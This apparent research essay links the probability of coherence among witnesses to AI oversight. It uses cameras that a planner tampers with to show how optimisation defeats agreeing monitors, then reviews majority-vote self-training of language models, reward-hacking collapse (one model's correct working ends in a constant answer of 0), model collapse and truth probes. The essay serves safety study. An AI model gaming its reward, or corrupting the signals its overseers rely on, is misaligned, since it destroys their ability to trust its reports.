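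Suppose instead that each witness is only four times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. One report naming Smith is still probably false, since it raises the probability of his guilt only from 0.1 to 0.2. But if five witnesses name him, the odds on his guilt are about 6.4 to 1. Their agreement is this strong only because liars would normally spread their accusations over nine names. BonJour was therefore right that agreement among probable liars can be convincing. Lewis was right too, because each report on its own doubled the probability of Smith's guilt.

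Roche suggests that by a report with "no credibility" BonJour meant one that is as likely to be false as true, rather than one that leaves the claim's probability unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards this meaning as non-standard. If the diamond is as likely to be there as not, the two meanings coincide, because a report that doesn't change the probability leaves it at one half. The question of whether the diamond is there also has only one false answer, so all false reports will agree.

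Duddy (2013), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, shows that the theorem does not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. Suppose two of the worst witnesses, those nine times as likely to be liars, name Smith and give the colour of the thief's hat, which could equally well have been any of ten colours. If Smith is guilty, both saw the same hat and must name the same colour. If he is innocent, both are inventing, and their colours match one time in ten. A match therefore raises the probability of his guilt from 0.1 to about 0.53, although neither report alone affects it. Each report still had some credibility of its own, because it made the full story, Smith in a green hat, ten times as probable as before.

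### Three cameras and one act of tampering

Suppose the diamond is as likely to be in the vault as not. Each camera always shows the diamond when it is there, but also shows it 10% of the time when it is gone, perhaps because the image has frozen. If the cameras fail independently, each one that shows the diamond multiplies the odds that it is there by 1/0.1 = 10, so three agreeing cameras raise the odds from even to 1000 to 1.

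Agreement among sources supports a claim only to the extent that the sources are independent. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, describe two ways that independence can fail. Three people report that a murderer wore a butler's jacket, that he used a kitchen knife and that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. Their reports are weak evidence if they made up the story together, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them guessed the rest from it. The vault would have the second problem if a warning light counted as a second source alongside the camera, even though the software driving the light reads the camera image.

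Tampering can connect the cameras even if they share no such software. Let t be the probability, given that the diamond is gone, that one act has set every camera to show it. This might be a change to the recorder that stores all the images. If no such act has happened, the cameras fail independently as before. The probability that all n cameras show a missing diamond is then t + (1 − t)(0.1)ⁿ, so the odds that the diamond is there are

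1 / (t + (1 − t)(0.1)ⁿ) to 1.

| Agreeing cameras | t = 0 | t = 0.02 | t = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 1 | 8.5 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 100 to 1 | 34 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 3 | 1000 to 1 | 48 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 10 | 10 billion to 1 | just under 50 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |

A 2% chance of such an act cuts the odds from three cameras by a factor of about twenty. Adding more cameras can't raise the odds above 1/t, which is 50 to 1. A tenth camera protects the owners against independent faults, but three cameras were already very unlikely to all fail independently. Shared errors remain because they affect every source in the same way and so don't cancel. If three cameras show the diamond and it turns out to be gone, the probability that one act set them all is about 95%.

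A source that the tampering can't affect provides much stronger evidence. If a guard is only twice as likely to say the diamond is there when it is as when it is gone, then with t at 0.02, his saying so would raise the odds that it is there from 48 to 1 to about 95 to 1, provided that neither the tampering nor the pictures influenced him. No number of additional cameras that the tampering can affect could raise the odds that far.

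### Why choosing actions by their pictures raises t

A 2% chance might be a fair estimate for ordinary burglaries, most of which leave at least one camera untouched. It is much less reasonable for a planner that chooses actions based on the images they will produce.

Suppose that on half of all nights the planner finds a way to keep the diamond safe, and that on the other half the thief will succeed whatever the planner does. On nights when the thief succeeds, a system that ignored the pictures might make every camera show the diamond by accident 2% of the time. But the planner compares many candidate plans. Most lead to pictures of an empty pedestal on those nights, but if one leads to pictures of a diamond, the planner will select it. So t changes from the probability that a single action happens to make every camera show the diamond to the probability that the search finds at least one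 action that does.

If each candidate independently has a 2% chance of being such an action, the probability that k candidates include at least one is 1 − 0.98ᵏ. With 18 candidates this probability is about 0.3, which lowers the odds from three agreeing cameras to 3.3 to 1. With 100 candidates it is about 0.87 and the odds are only 1.15 to 1, so the cameras' agreement gives the owners almost no evidence, even though the cameras are as reliable as before.

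The example favors the planner by assuming that it protects the diamond whenever it can, even though doctored pictures would score just as well. But the example may also understate the prior odds, because a wider search might find a way to save the diamond on more nights. Extra cameras with separate wiring and recorders might also make it harder for the planner to find a way to tamper with the pictures. This would lower t, but the owners could not measure that benefit by counting how many cameras agree.

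### Putting a number on coherence

The theorem about worthless witnesses does not rule out a more modest claim, that if sources are independent and have some credibility, a more coherent set of reports is always more likely to be true than a less coherent one. To test this, philosophers needed a measure of coherence.

Lewis defines a set of claims as coherent if each claim becomes more probable when the others are true. This definition doesn't allow for degrees of coherence, and it misclassifies some sets. Olsson imagines a town where the students are exactly the people who like parties, the people in their eighties are exactly the birdwatchers, and hardly anyone belongs to both groups. Four witnesses say, respectively, that a suspect is a student, likes parties, is in his eighties and watches birds. These claims meet Lewis's definition because the first two support each other, as do the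 last two, but the two pairs fit together very badly.

Two simple measures give degrees of coherence. The overlap measure, which David Glass and Olsson proposed separately, is

P(A and B) / P(A or B),

and Tomoji Shogenji's measure is

P(A and B) / (P(A) · P(B)).

The table applies them to pairs of witnesses, assuming ten equally likely suspects.

| What the two witnesses say | P(A and B) | Overlap | Shogenji |
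|---|---|---|---|
| Both: "Steve" | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Both: "Steve, Martin or David" | 0.3 | 1 | 3.3 |
| "Steve, Martin or David" and "Steve, John or James" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The joint probability in the second column can't serve as a measure of coherence, because it is the same for the full agreement in the first row and the partial agreement in the last. Overlap measures how far the witnesses agree, while Shogenji's measure captures how striking their agreement is, so it is higher when they name one man instead of three.

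Suppose one person tells us that Tweety is a bird, a second that Tweety can't fly, and a third that Tweety is a penguin. The third claim makes the story more coherent, but the three claims together can't be more probable than the first two alone. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield concluded from cases like this that coherence doesn't make truth more likely. Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that we should compare the probabilities *given the reports*. The third person's testimony may make all three claims together more probable than the first two were before it. A measure of coherence is called truth-conducive if a higher value always means a higher probability, given the reports, that all the claims are true, other things being equal.

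### No measure always follows the truth

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, proved that no measure based on the probabilities of the claims is truth-conducive in this sense. They consider independent sources that are all equally reliable. Let x be the probability that a source reports a claim when it is false, divided by the probability that it does so when it is true. Reliability is 1 − x, so it is 0 for a source that answers at random and 1 for a source that never reports a falsehood. If aᵢ is the prior probability that exactly i of the n claims are false, the probability that they are all true, given the reports, is

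a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ).

Their example has two sets of three claims:

| | None false | One false | Two false | All false | Probability of truth at reliability 0.9 | At reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Second set | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Good sources rarely make two mistakes, so the main danger is a single false claim, which is more probable in the first set. With poor sources, the second set is less likely to be true because it has a large chance of containing two false claims. Both sets were equally probable before the reports, and the sources are equally reliable in each comparison. So whichever set we call more coherent, under any definition of coherence, there is a level of reliability at which it is less likely to be true than the other.

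Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, obtained a similar result for just two witnesses who make the same claim. Each is fully reliable with probability r. Otherwise the witness pays no attention to the facts and makes the claim with a probability equal to its prior probability, h. When both make the claim, its probability becomes

(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h)).

If r is 0.5 and the witnesses agree on a claim, the formula gives the claim a probability of 0.90 if its prior was 0.5, and 0.93 if it was more surprising, with a prior of 0.1. The surprising claim ends up more probable because unreliable witnesses would seldom both have reported it. If r is 0.1, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.33. Shogenji's measure rates agreement on the surprising claim as more coherent, which is the wrong ranking when r is 0.1. A measure that ranked the two the other way would be wrong when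 r is 0.5. The overlap measure avoids both errors by giving every full agreement the value 1, but then it can't distinguish the two cases.

Overlap can also mislead when groups of sources differ in size. Olsson describes two people who both say that a die landed on one, and a hundred people of whom 99 say "one" and the last says "one or two". The two people's reports overlap perfectly and the hundred people's don't, but anyone who had bet on the die would trust the hundred more.

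Bovens and Hartmann concluded that we should stop expecting to rank every pair of sets by coherence. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, they compare how much a set of reports raises our confidence with how much fully agreeing reports would have raised it. One set is at least as coherent as another only if it does at least as well on this measure at every level of reliability. As a result, some pairs, including the two in the table, cannot be ranked.

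### What the replies save

Huemer (2011), in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, took back his earlier argument against coherentism. He now thinks that conditional independence demands too much. If sources have zero credibility separately, their agreement supports A whenever

P(E₂ | E₁, A) > P(E₂ | E₁, ¬A).

In words, the condition is that once the first source has reported A, the second is more likely to report it if A is true than if A is false. This condition is useful for the cameras because tampering makes their reports conditionally dependent. When t is 0.02 and the first camera shows a diamond, the second is certain to show one if the diamond is there and has about a 25% chance of showing one if it isn't. The second camera therefore multiplies the odds that the diamond is there by about 4 instead of 10. When t is 0.3, it multiplies them by only 1.2.

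Huemer noticed that if a single report leaves the probability of A unchanged but agreement raises it, then A also becomes more probable when neither source reports it. To avoid this consequence, he redefined a lack of credibility so that a report changes nothing if the other source fails to back it up. All the conditions can then be true together. However, we usually hear the first report before we know what the second source will say. Since the second source might raise the probability of A by backing up the report, and would leave it unchanged otherwise, the first report already makes A more probable on balance. That is the initial credibility Lewis asked for. Huemer has shown that coherentism is compatible with probability theory, but a coherentist still needs some reason to think that the inequality holds, and Huemer himself doesn't find coherentism plausible.

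Huemer also objects to the assumption that coherence depends only on what the reports say. One witness who makes a claim twice produces the same contents as two witnesses who make it once each, but only the second is impressive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that giving up this assumption abandons one of the clearest intuitions about coherence, that it is a property of the reports' contents. Huemer's example gives overseers a good reason to look at where reports came from as well as what they say.

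Other replies concern the phrase "other things being equal". Huemer (2006), reviewing Olsson's book *Against Coherence*, pointed out that Shogenji's measure rises with the probability of truth if we compare only sets whose individual claims have the same prior probabilities. Olsson refuses to hold these priors fixed because Shogenji's measure is calculated partly from them. In 2011 Huemer proposed holding the joint prior fixed as well, but then Shogenji's measure can't vary at all. Schupbach argues that under some plausible conditions coherence can still vary and is truth-conducive. The risk is that we hold so much equal that coherence becomes truth-conducive by definition.

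Roche doesn't dispute the mathematics but denies that it counts against coherentism. Coherentists say that only beliefs can *justify* beliefs, and this allows a belief to be a good indicator of the truth without being justified. Roche adapts BonJour's example of Norman, who is reliably clairvoyant but doesn't know it. Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York. A coherentist will say that the belief is unjustified, because nothing else Norman believes supports it. But the President is much more likely to be in New York if Norman believes it than if he doesn't, so the belief has individual credibility. This seems right, and it means that the witness theorem doesn't refute coherentism as a theory of justification. It doesn't show that agreement can make up for sources that have no connection with the facts.

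Coherence may still be a reasonable rule of thumb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which higher coherence usually came with higher probability, on almost all the established measures of coherence. Incoherence is also a useful warning. If one camera shows a diamond and another shows an empty pedestal, the owners know that at least one camera is wrong and can go and look. They get no such warning if tampering makes all the cameras agree.

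## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

An overseer without an answer key can ask a language model the same question many times and choose the most common answer, which is usually correct more often than a single answer is. Since 2025, researchers have also trained models by rewarding every answer that matches the most common one. These rewards make the model more likely to give that answer the next time it is asked.

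### One round of majority-vote training

The best-known version is test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced for questions without known answers. Reinforcement learning is training that makes outputs more probable when they earn a reward. A round has five steps:

1. The model writes 64 solutions to a question, with enough randomness that they differ.
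2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution.
3. The commonest answer becomes the label, whether or not it is correct.
4. A solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Training makes the rewarded solutions more probable, and the next round starts from the changed model.

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 55% of the time and the correct answer the other 45%. If it answers nine times, the wrong answer wins the vote whenever it appears at least five times. The probability of this is

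Σ C(9, k) · 0.55ᵏ · 0.45⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.62, summed over k = 5, …, 9.

Sampling more answers makes the wrong one more likely to win the vote. With 63 answers, it wins about 79% of the time. The answers are sampled independently, but they aren't independent evidence about the fact, because the same parameters produced all of them. More samples only show more reliably which answer the model gives most often. If a few rounds of training raise the wrong answer's probability to 65%, it will win 83% of nine-answer votes. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, this reward drives the probability of the most common answer to 1, whether or not it is correct.

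### Gains larger than the vote can explain

The first results were very good. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on the 500 competition problems of the MATH-500 test without showing it the answers. Its accuracy rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, close to what training on the correct answers achieved. Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta, went from 48.6% to 63.7%. But on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the Qwen model slipped from 29.1% to 27.7%.

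*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) points out that if training had only taught the Qwen model to always give its original majority answer, its final accuracy would have equalled the accuracy of those majorities, which was 66.4% with 64 votes. Its final accuracy was higher, so training must have turned some wrong majorities into correct ones.

Part of the explanation is that a wrong label can still produce correct rewards. Suppose the correct answer is 7 and ten solutions give the answers 12, 12, 12 and seven other wrong numbers, all different. The label is 12, so three solutions are wrongly rewarded, but the other seven correctly receive nothing. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, Zuo and colleagues found that only 37% of the initial labels were correct but 92% of the rewards were. The model's errors were so scattered that its most frequent answer made up 16.6%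 of all answers. This can't happen with the two-answer question above, where a wrong label makes every reward wrong.

Some of these gains may not come from the votes. Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models also improve when the rewards are unrelated to correctness.

### Collapse

With longer training, accuracy often falls. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained the same Qwen model on 17,398 competition problems. At first, its accuracy on other problems rose about as fast as it did when trained with correct labels. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then fell steeply as the reward rose sharply. By then the model was writing a nearly random string of text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. A model that always gives the same answer always matches the majority vote, so it earns the maximum reward.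 This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal in a way that defeats its purpose.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an especially clear case. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, a Qwen model with three billion parameters gave 0 as its final answer to every problem. Because all its samples agreed, it earned the full reward, and an overseer who saw only the agreement would have seen a perfect score. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0. The paper's second example also has the right formula in the working and 0 as the answer. By the distinctions drawn for the vault, this looks like misreporting rather than a world model that has drifted.

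He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested rewards that a model computes from its own outputs, including rewards for confidence. With every reward, performance rose and then fell, and the timing depended mainly on the starting model. Such training strengthens the model's initial preferences, so it helps when confident answers tend to be correct and hurts when they don't.

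Training can also do harm while the average score is still rising. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual questions through training on three models. Only 0.7% of questions went from unsolved to solved, while 21.6% lost accuracy. On MATH-500, a small Llama model's average score rose from 43.9% to 52.1% even though it got worse at more than half of the questions. It gained mostly by becoming more reliable on questions it could already answer. On the questions that ended badly, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes but almost none by the last third of training.

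### Why wrong labels can cancel

Wilson and colleagues explain the gains by considering a batch of questions together. The rewards on each question produce a gradient, a list of small changes to the model's parameters. The training program adds up the gradients of perhaps 256 questions and applies the total. Since all the questions use the same parameters, each question's gradient also affects the answers to other questions. At the batch sizes they measured, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question, and the damage depends on whether many wrong labels push the model in the same direction.

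Let G_true be the total gradient when the correct answers serve as labels, and G_vote the total when the majority answers do. Then

G_vote = (1 − β) · G_true + E,

where E is perpendicular to G_true. The number β measures *shrinkage*. Shrinkage alone would leave the model moving in the right direction but less far, as if the developers had chosen a smaller step. E is *misdirection*, which moves the model somewhere else. Write R for the length of E divided by the length of G_true. If a share ε of the B questions have a wrong majority label, then

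R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g].

Here s_g is the typical length of one question's correct gradient, and s_e is the typical length of one wrong label's misdirection. ρ_g is the average cosine between the correct gradients of different questions, and ρ_e is the same average for their misdirections. A value of 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means they have no common direction.

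Suppose that 40% of the labels are wrong, that s_e equals s_g and that ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors have no common direction, a batch of 256 questions gives an update about 14° away from the correct one, and a batch of 2,560 gives one only about 5° away, because the correct gradients add up while the errors largely cancel. But if the errors are shared, like those of cameras connected to one recorder, and line up as well as the correct gradients do, the batch of 256 is about 24° off, and increasing the batch size can't reduce that below about 22°.

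### The measurements

Wilson and colleagues measured the gradients on five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Most of a question's gradient is specific to that question, so even correct-label updates differ when they come from different questions. To get a baseline, the researchers split the questions into two halves and compared updates across them. Two correct-label updates had cosines between 0.37 and 0.84, depending on the model. A majority-label update on one half usually matched a correct-label update on the other about as well. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the cosine was 0.600 with majority labels and 0.606 with correct ones.

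Dividing the cosine between the two kinds of update by √(YZ) corrects for which questions fell into which half. Y is the agreement of correct-label updates with each other, and Z is the same measure for majority-vote updates. The result estimates what the cosine would be with unlimited questions. It was between 0.997 and 1.013 for all five models, with values above 1 due to sampling error. On 76 questions in the first training batch whose majority answer was wrong, the combined update still made correct answers more probable in 82% of cases.

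The comparison leaves out questions where the sampled answers were all right or all wrong, since correct labels give no gradient there. Majority voting can still produce a gradient on the all-wrong questions, but it can only reward mistakes there.

The researchers started with correct rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and flipped some of them to separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their structure. They flipped the rewards either at random or by a rule that marked the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest wrong solutions as correct.

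| Rewards flipped | Cosine with the correct update, random flips | Cosine, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| about 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

At 30%, the rule pointed the update slightly away from the correct direction, even though it got as many rewards right as random flips did. Majority voting got 7.5% of the rewards wrong on this model, and its cosine was 0.997. A separately trained reward model, which scores solutions by features it has learned to associate with good ones, had a cosine of 0.982. More questions would not remove this small shortfall.

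Cancellation can't be the full explanation, because models differ in how well they tolerate wrong labels. Rahman and colleagues replaced the correct labels of some questions with each model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted. Llama models did worse once half the labels were corrupted, and so did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which rarely appear in their training data. The Llama model learned corrupted mathematics labels almost as quickly as correct ones, which suggests that it was memorising answers.

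### How far the comparison with witnesses goes

Wilson's condition resembles the independence that witnesses need for their agreement to count as evidence. Shared errors limit the benefit of adding questions, just as they limited the benefit of adding cameras. Independence is not enough in either case. If each correct reward is flipped at random with probability ε, the expected update is (1 − 2ε) times the correct one. At ε = 0.5 the expected update is zero for a batch of any size, which matches the theorem that agreement among independent witnesses is no evidence if none of them is individually credible.

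But witnesses testify about the same claim, and their agreement makes it more probable. Wilson's labels concern different questions. When their errors cancel, the total change to the parameters is right, but the wrong labels are still wrong. The cancellation therefore gives an overseer no reason to trust the majority answer to any particular question. The nine answers in the example all come from one model, so they will share any misconception it has.

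Each update also changes the model that casts the next votes, whereas witnesses don't change when a court believes them. Errors that are unrelated at first may therefore align later. Wilson and colleagues looked for this over nine training steps. The errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the correct gradients, so the errors were accumulating slightly faster than they would by chance.

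When training ended after 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-answer vote on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with correct ones. Other researchers saw collapse only after hundreds of steps, so we can't tell from these measurements whether the errors would still cancel shortly before a collapse.

### How one answer spreads to every question

He and colleagues found that training on up to 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. This is puzzling if more questions help errors to cancel. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains it with a simple model in which N questions each have two possible answers, "+" and "−". The log-odds that the model answers "+" to question i are

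zᵢ = uᵢ + λv,

where uᵢ belongs to that question alone and v affects all of them. The shared part v might be a general leaning towards short answers or towards a particular number, and λ is its strength.

Half the questions start out leaning each way, so the pushes on v balance. Then the randomness of the votes nudges v slightly towards "+". As long as most questions are undecided, with probabilities between about 0.21 and 0.79 when three samples vote, the nudge tips more votes towards "+" and these votes push v further. The growth stops once the questions become confident in their own answers. But each question's own parameter receives only 1/N of the training, so with more questions they take longer to become confident. The shared part grows at the same rate whatever N is, because it collects the signal from all of them. Above a critical number of questions, v wins and every question ends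 with the same answer. This number is roughly

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F*/F(a)]),

where δ is the size of the initial nudge, F(a) is the average push on a question at its starting confidence a, and F* is the largest value this push can take.

For illustration, let δ be 0.01 and λ be 0.1. If the favoured answer to every question starts at 55%, the critical number is about 340. If it starts at 73%, the number is about 8,000. Above 79%, this simple model predicts no collapse. This pattern fits He and colleagues' finding that collapse comes sooner in less certain models.

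Ding also trained a small neural network without labels. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. Forecasts based on the network's initial state ranked the runs by risk but underestimated how often collapse would happen. They were right no more often than if they had predicted collapse every time.

### Which answer does a question lock into?

Even without a general collapse, each question tends to settle on one answer. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, predict which one. They describe training as a race between the two answers that lead at the start. Every vote moves the gap between them partly at random. Once one answer is well ahead, it wins most votes and each win extends its lead, so the luck of the early votes matters most. In the simplest case, the runner-up wins with the probability that a standard normal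 random variable exceeds

d / (σ√η).

Here d is the initial gap in log-odds, η measures how strongly one vote moves the gap, and σ is a constant that depends on the number of answers per vote and the starting probabilities. The runner-up wins if random variation across the votes favors it enough to overcome its initial deficit, and larger training steps increase the effect of this variation.

For the question with a wrong answer at 55% and a correct one at 45%, the gap is ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20, and σ is about 0.46 for votes among nine answers. With η at 0.1, the median in the main experiment, the wrong answer ends up winning about 92% of the time, compared with 62% of the first votes. With η at 0.01, the correct answer would almost never win.

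The law needs a correction for real networks, because votes also push down the answers ranked third and below. These answers share parameters with the top two, so pushing them down also pushes down the top two, often by different amounts. This "spillover" can make the runner-up the most likely answer. The corrected law adds a shift to the gap d, and the researchers calculate that shift from the network before training.

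They tested the theory on 500 multiple-choice questions with ten options each, using two Qwen models and one Llama model. Before any training, they simulated the race for each run and fixed the resulting forecasts. They compared these with forecasts from a standard statistical model that had access to the actual outcomes of other runs, scoring both by the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The simulation's forecasts were better by 0.057 to 0.084, with errors between about 0.12 and 0.16 for questions trained one at a time. The formula with spillover did almost as well as the simulation. The formula without it fitted the outcomes only if they assumed training steps 12 to 40 times larger than the actual ones.

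The probabilities were less reliable than the ranking. They were somewhat overconfident for the two smaller models and underconfident for the larger one. The answers were single letters, so nobody knows whether the law carries over to long chains of reasoning. In the sets that the researchers went on training for 300 steps, no other answer overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 questions that had locked in.

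These results seem to conflict with Wilson and colleagues' finding that a question's own label hardly affects how the model answers it. The difference may be how often the model saw the same questions. Hwang and colleagues trained on one question at a time or on sets of up to 64, and Lin and colleagues trained on small test sets that the model saw repeatedly. Wilson and colleagues used large batches of varied questions and tested on others. Within 20 steps, the majority answer became correct on 13 of 66 hard problems where it had been wrong, while only 4.4% of correct majority answers became wrong. They expect their result to fail when a model revisits the same questions until errors accumulate. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes both effects in one small model. The model improved on some unsolved problems, perhaps through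 reasoning shared with related ones, but repeated rewards for wrong majority answers made it worse on others.

### When does exploration prevent collapse?

Developers can add exploration, which is any term in the reward or training objective that keeps the model's answers varied. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculated how strong it must be for a single question. When exploration is weak, the model is stable only if it has collapsed onto one answer. When exploration is strong, the model is stable only if it spreads its probability over many answers. At intermediate strengths, the outcome depends on where the model starts. For a simplified agreement reward and a pull of strength c towards giving n answers equally often, this intermediate range runs from c = 1/n to c = n/(4(n − 1)), or from 0.10 to about 0.28 with ten answers.

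Another kind of exploration is a bonus for rare answers, equal to c times the negative logarithm of the answer's share of the vote. Consider a group of G answers of which all but one agree. The dissenter earns c·ln G. Each of the others earns 1 for agreeing, plus c·ln(G/(G − 1)). The dissenter therefore earns more if

c · ln(G − 1) > 1.

For groups of eight, c must exceed 0.514. The usual training method divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. When nearly all the answers agree, the standard deviation is small, so the division enlarges the reward for agreement. A bonus added after the division isn't enlarged, so it has to be two to three times as strong.

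Hwang and Hwang tested this on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the leading answer was initially wrong for half of them. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems they tracked had collapsed after 200 steps. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division reduced this to at most 2%, while adding it after the division left 62% to 77% collapsed.

The bonus prevented collapse but lowered accuracy on a single attempt, which was 36.5% with the bonus and 48.1% without it. The share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32 attempts was higher with the bonus, at 71% compared with 56%. The bonus can't correct a wrong majority, because it treats all answers alike. In the single-question theory it leaves their order unchanged, so an answer that starts in second place stays there. It only keeps the correct answer available for a separate selector to choose. When another model chose the best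 of 32 solutions, accuracy was 56.9% with the bonus and 52.6% without it. The untrained model reached 60.3% with the same selector, so on these problems the overseers would have done better to use the selector without the training.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check solutions before the model learns from them. This check can overturn a popular wrong answer that training on the vote alone would have reinforced.

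### Training on generated data

A related failure occurs when a new model learns from text or images that an earlier model produced, with no vote or reward involved. Suppose that 1% of the sentences in a large collection concern some rare subject, and a model estimates this share from 100 of them. There is a 37% chance that the sample contains no such sentence. The model then never writes about the subject, and later models that learn only from its output can't recover it. More generally, if the true share is p and each generation learns only from n sentences by the previous one, the variance of the estimated share after t generations is

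p(1 − p) · [1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵗ].

It keeps growing until the share has drifted to 0 or 1. Every model along the way may fit its own training data well, so checking that fit would not reveal the drift.

Shumailov and colleagues made this problem widely known in 2024 with *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original data in each round.

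Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers rarely discard old data. They kept all the real data and added each model generation's output to it. For linear regression, they proved that the error then stays below a fixed limit, whereas it grows in proportion to the number of generations if each new dataset replaces the last. Their experiments with language models and image generators showed the same contrast.

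The rare subject shows why accumulation helps. If each model learns from everything produced so far, the k-th batch of n sentences makes up only 1/k of the data. The variance of the estimated share is then at most

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) · p(1 − p)/n ≈ 1.64 · p(1 − p)/n,

so the typical error never exceeds about 1.3 times that of a model trained on the real sentences alone.

Keeping real data prevents random errors from building up over generations, but it can't correct errors already in that data. If the vault's camera was facing a photograph of the diamond when it recorded the original images, keeping those images would preserve the false reading.

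## Can consistency alone pick out what a model takes to be true?

A model can answer wrongly even when it has the information to answer correctly, as the Qwen model did with the sugar solution. Some researchers have therefore looked for consistency inside the model instead of among its answers, hoping to find what it takes to be true regardless of what it answers.

### Searching for something that behaves like truth

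The best-known attempt is contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced for yes-no questions. While a language model processes a text, it computes activations, which are long lists of numbers representing what it has read so far. The method trains a probe, a small classifier that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1. It needs no answer key:

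1. Write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word came last.
4. Train the probe so that its outputs for the two texts, p⁺ and p⁻, behave like the probabilities of a statement and its negation.

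For each question, training tries to make this sum small:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term penalises inconsistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this by always answering 0.5, so the second term penalises low confidence. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the terms are 0.01 and 0.04. If it gives 0.5 to both, they are 0 and 0.25. To answer a question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85 in the first case.

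Exactly one of the two texts is true, so a perfect truth detector would output 1 for the true text and 0 for the false one, making both terms zero. Burns and colleagues expected few other features of a model's activations to behave this way.

The researchers tested the method on ten datasets, including film reviews and common-sense questions. Averaged over five models, its accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for their bias towards one answer. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy did not fall. The drop may have occurred because the longer prompt was unusual for the model, since adding correctly answered questions had a similar effect.

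The formula doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", because a probe that swaps every answer is just as consistent. For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate, which requires an answer key. They also suggested a way to choose without one. Two statements joined by "and" can't be true more often than either statement alone, so the "true" end should be the one that contains fewer of these combinations.

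The researchers also tried a method that does not use the laws of probability. It takes the difference between the two activations for each question and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. Its accuracy was 70.1%, only 1.1 percentage points lower than that of the consistency-based method, which was already a sign that consistency was contributing little.

### Every pattern of answers passes the test

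Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the formula has nothing to do with truth in particular. Take any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It might assign 1 to questions with an even number of letters. Now suppose a probe outputs

p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h.

The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence term is also 0, because one of h and 1 − h is always 0, so the probe has the best possible score. The average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is h, so the probe answers "Yes" to exactly the questions with an even number of letters.

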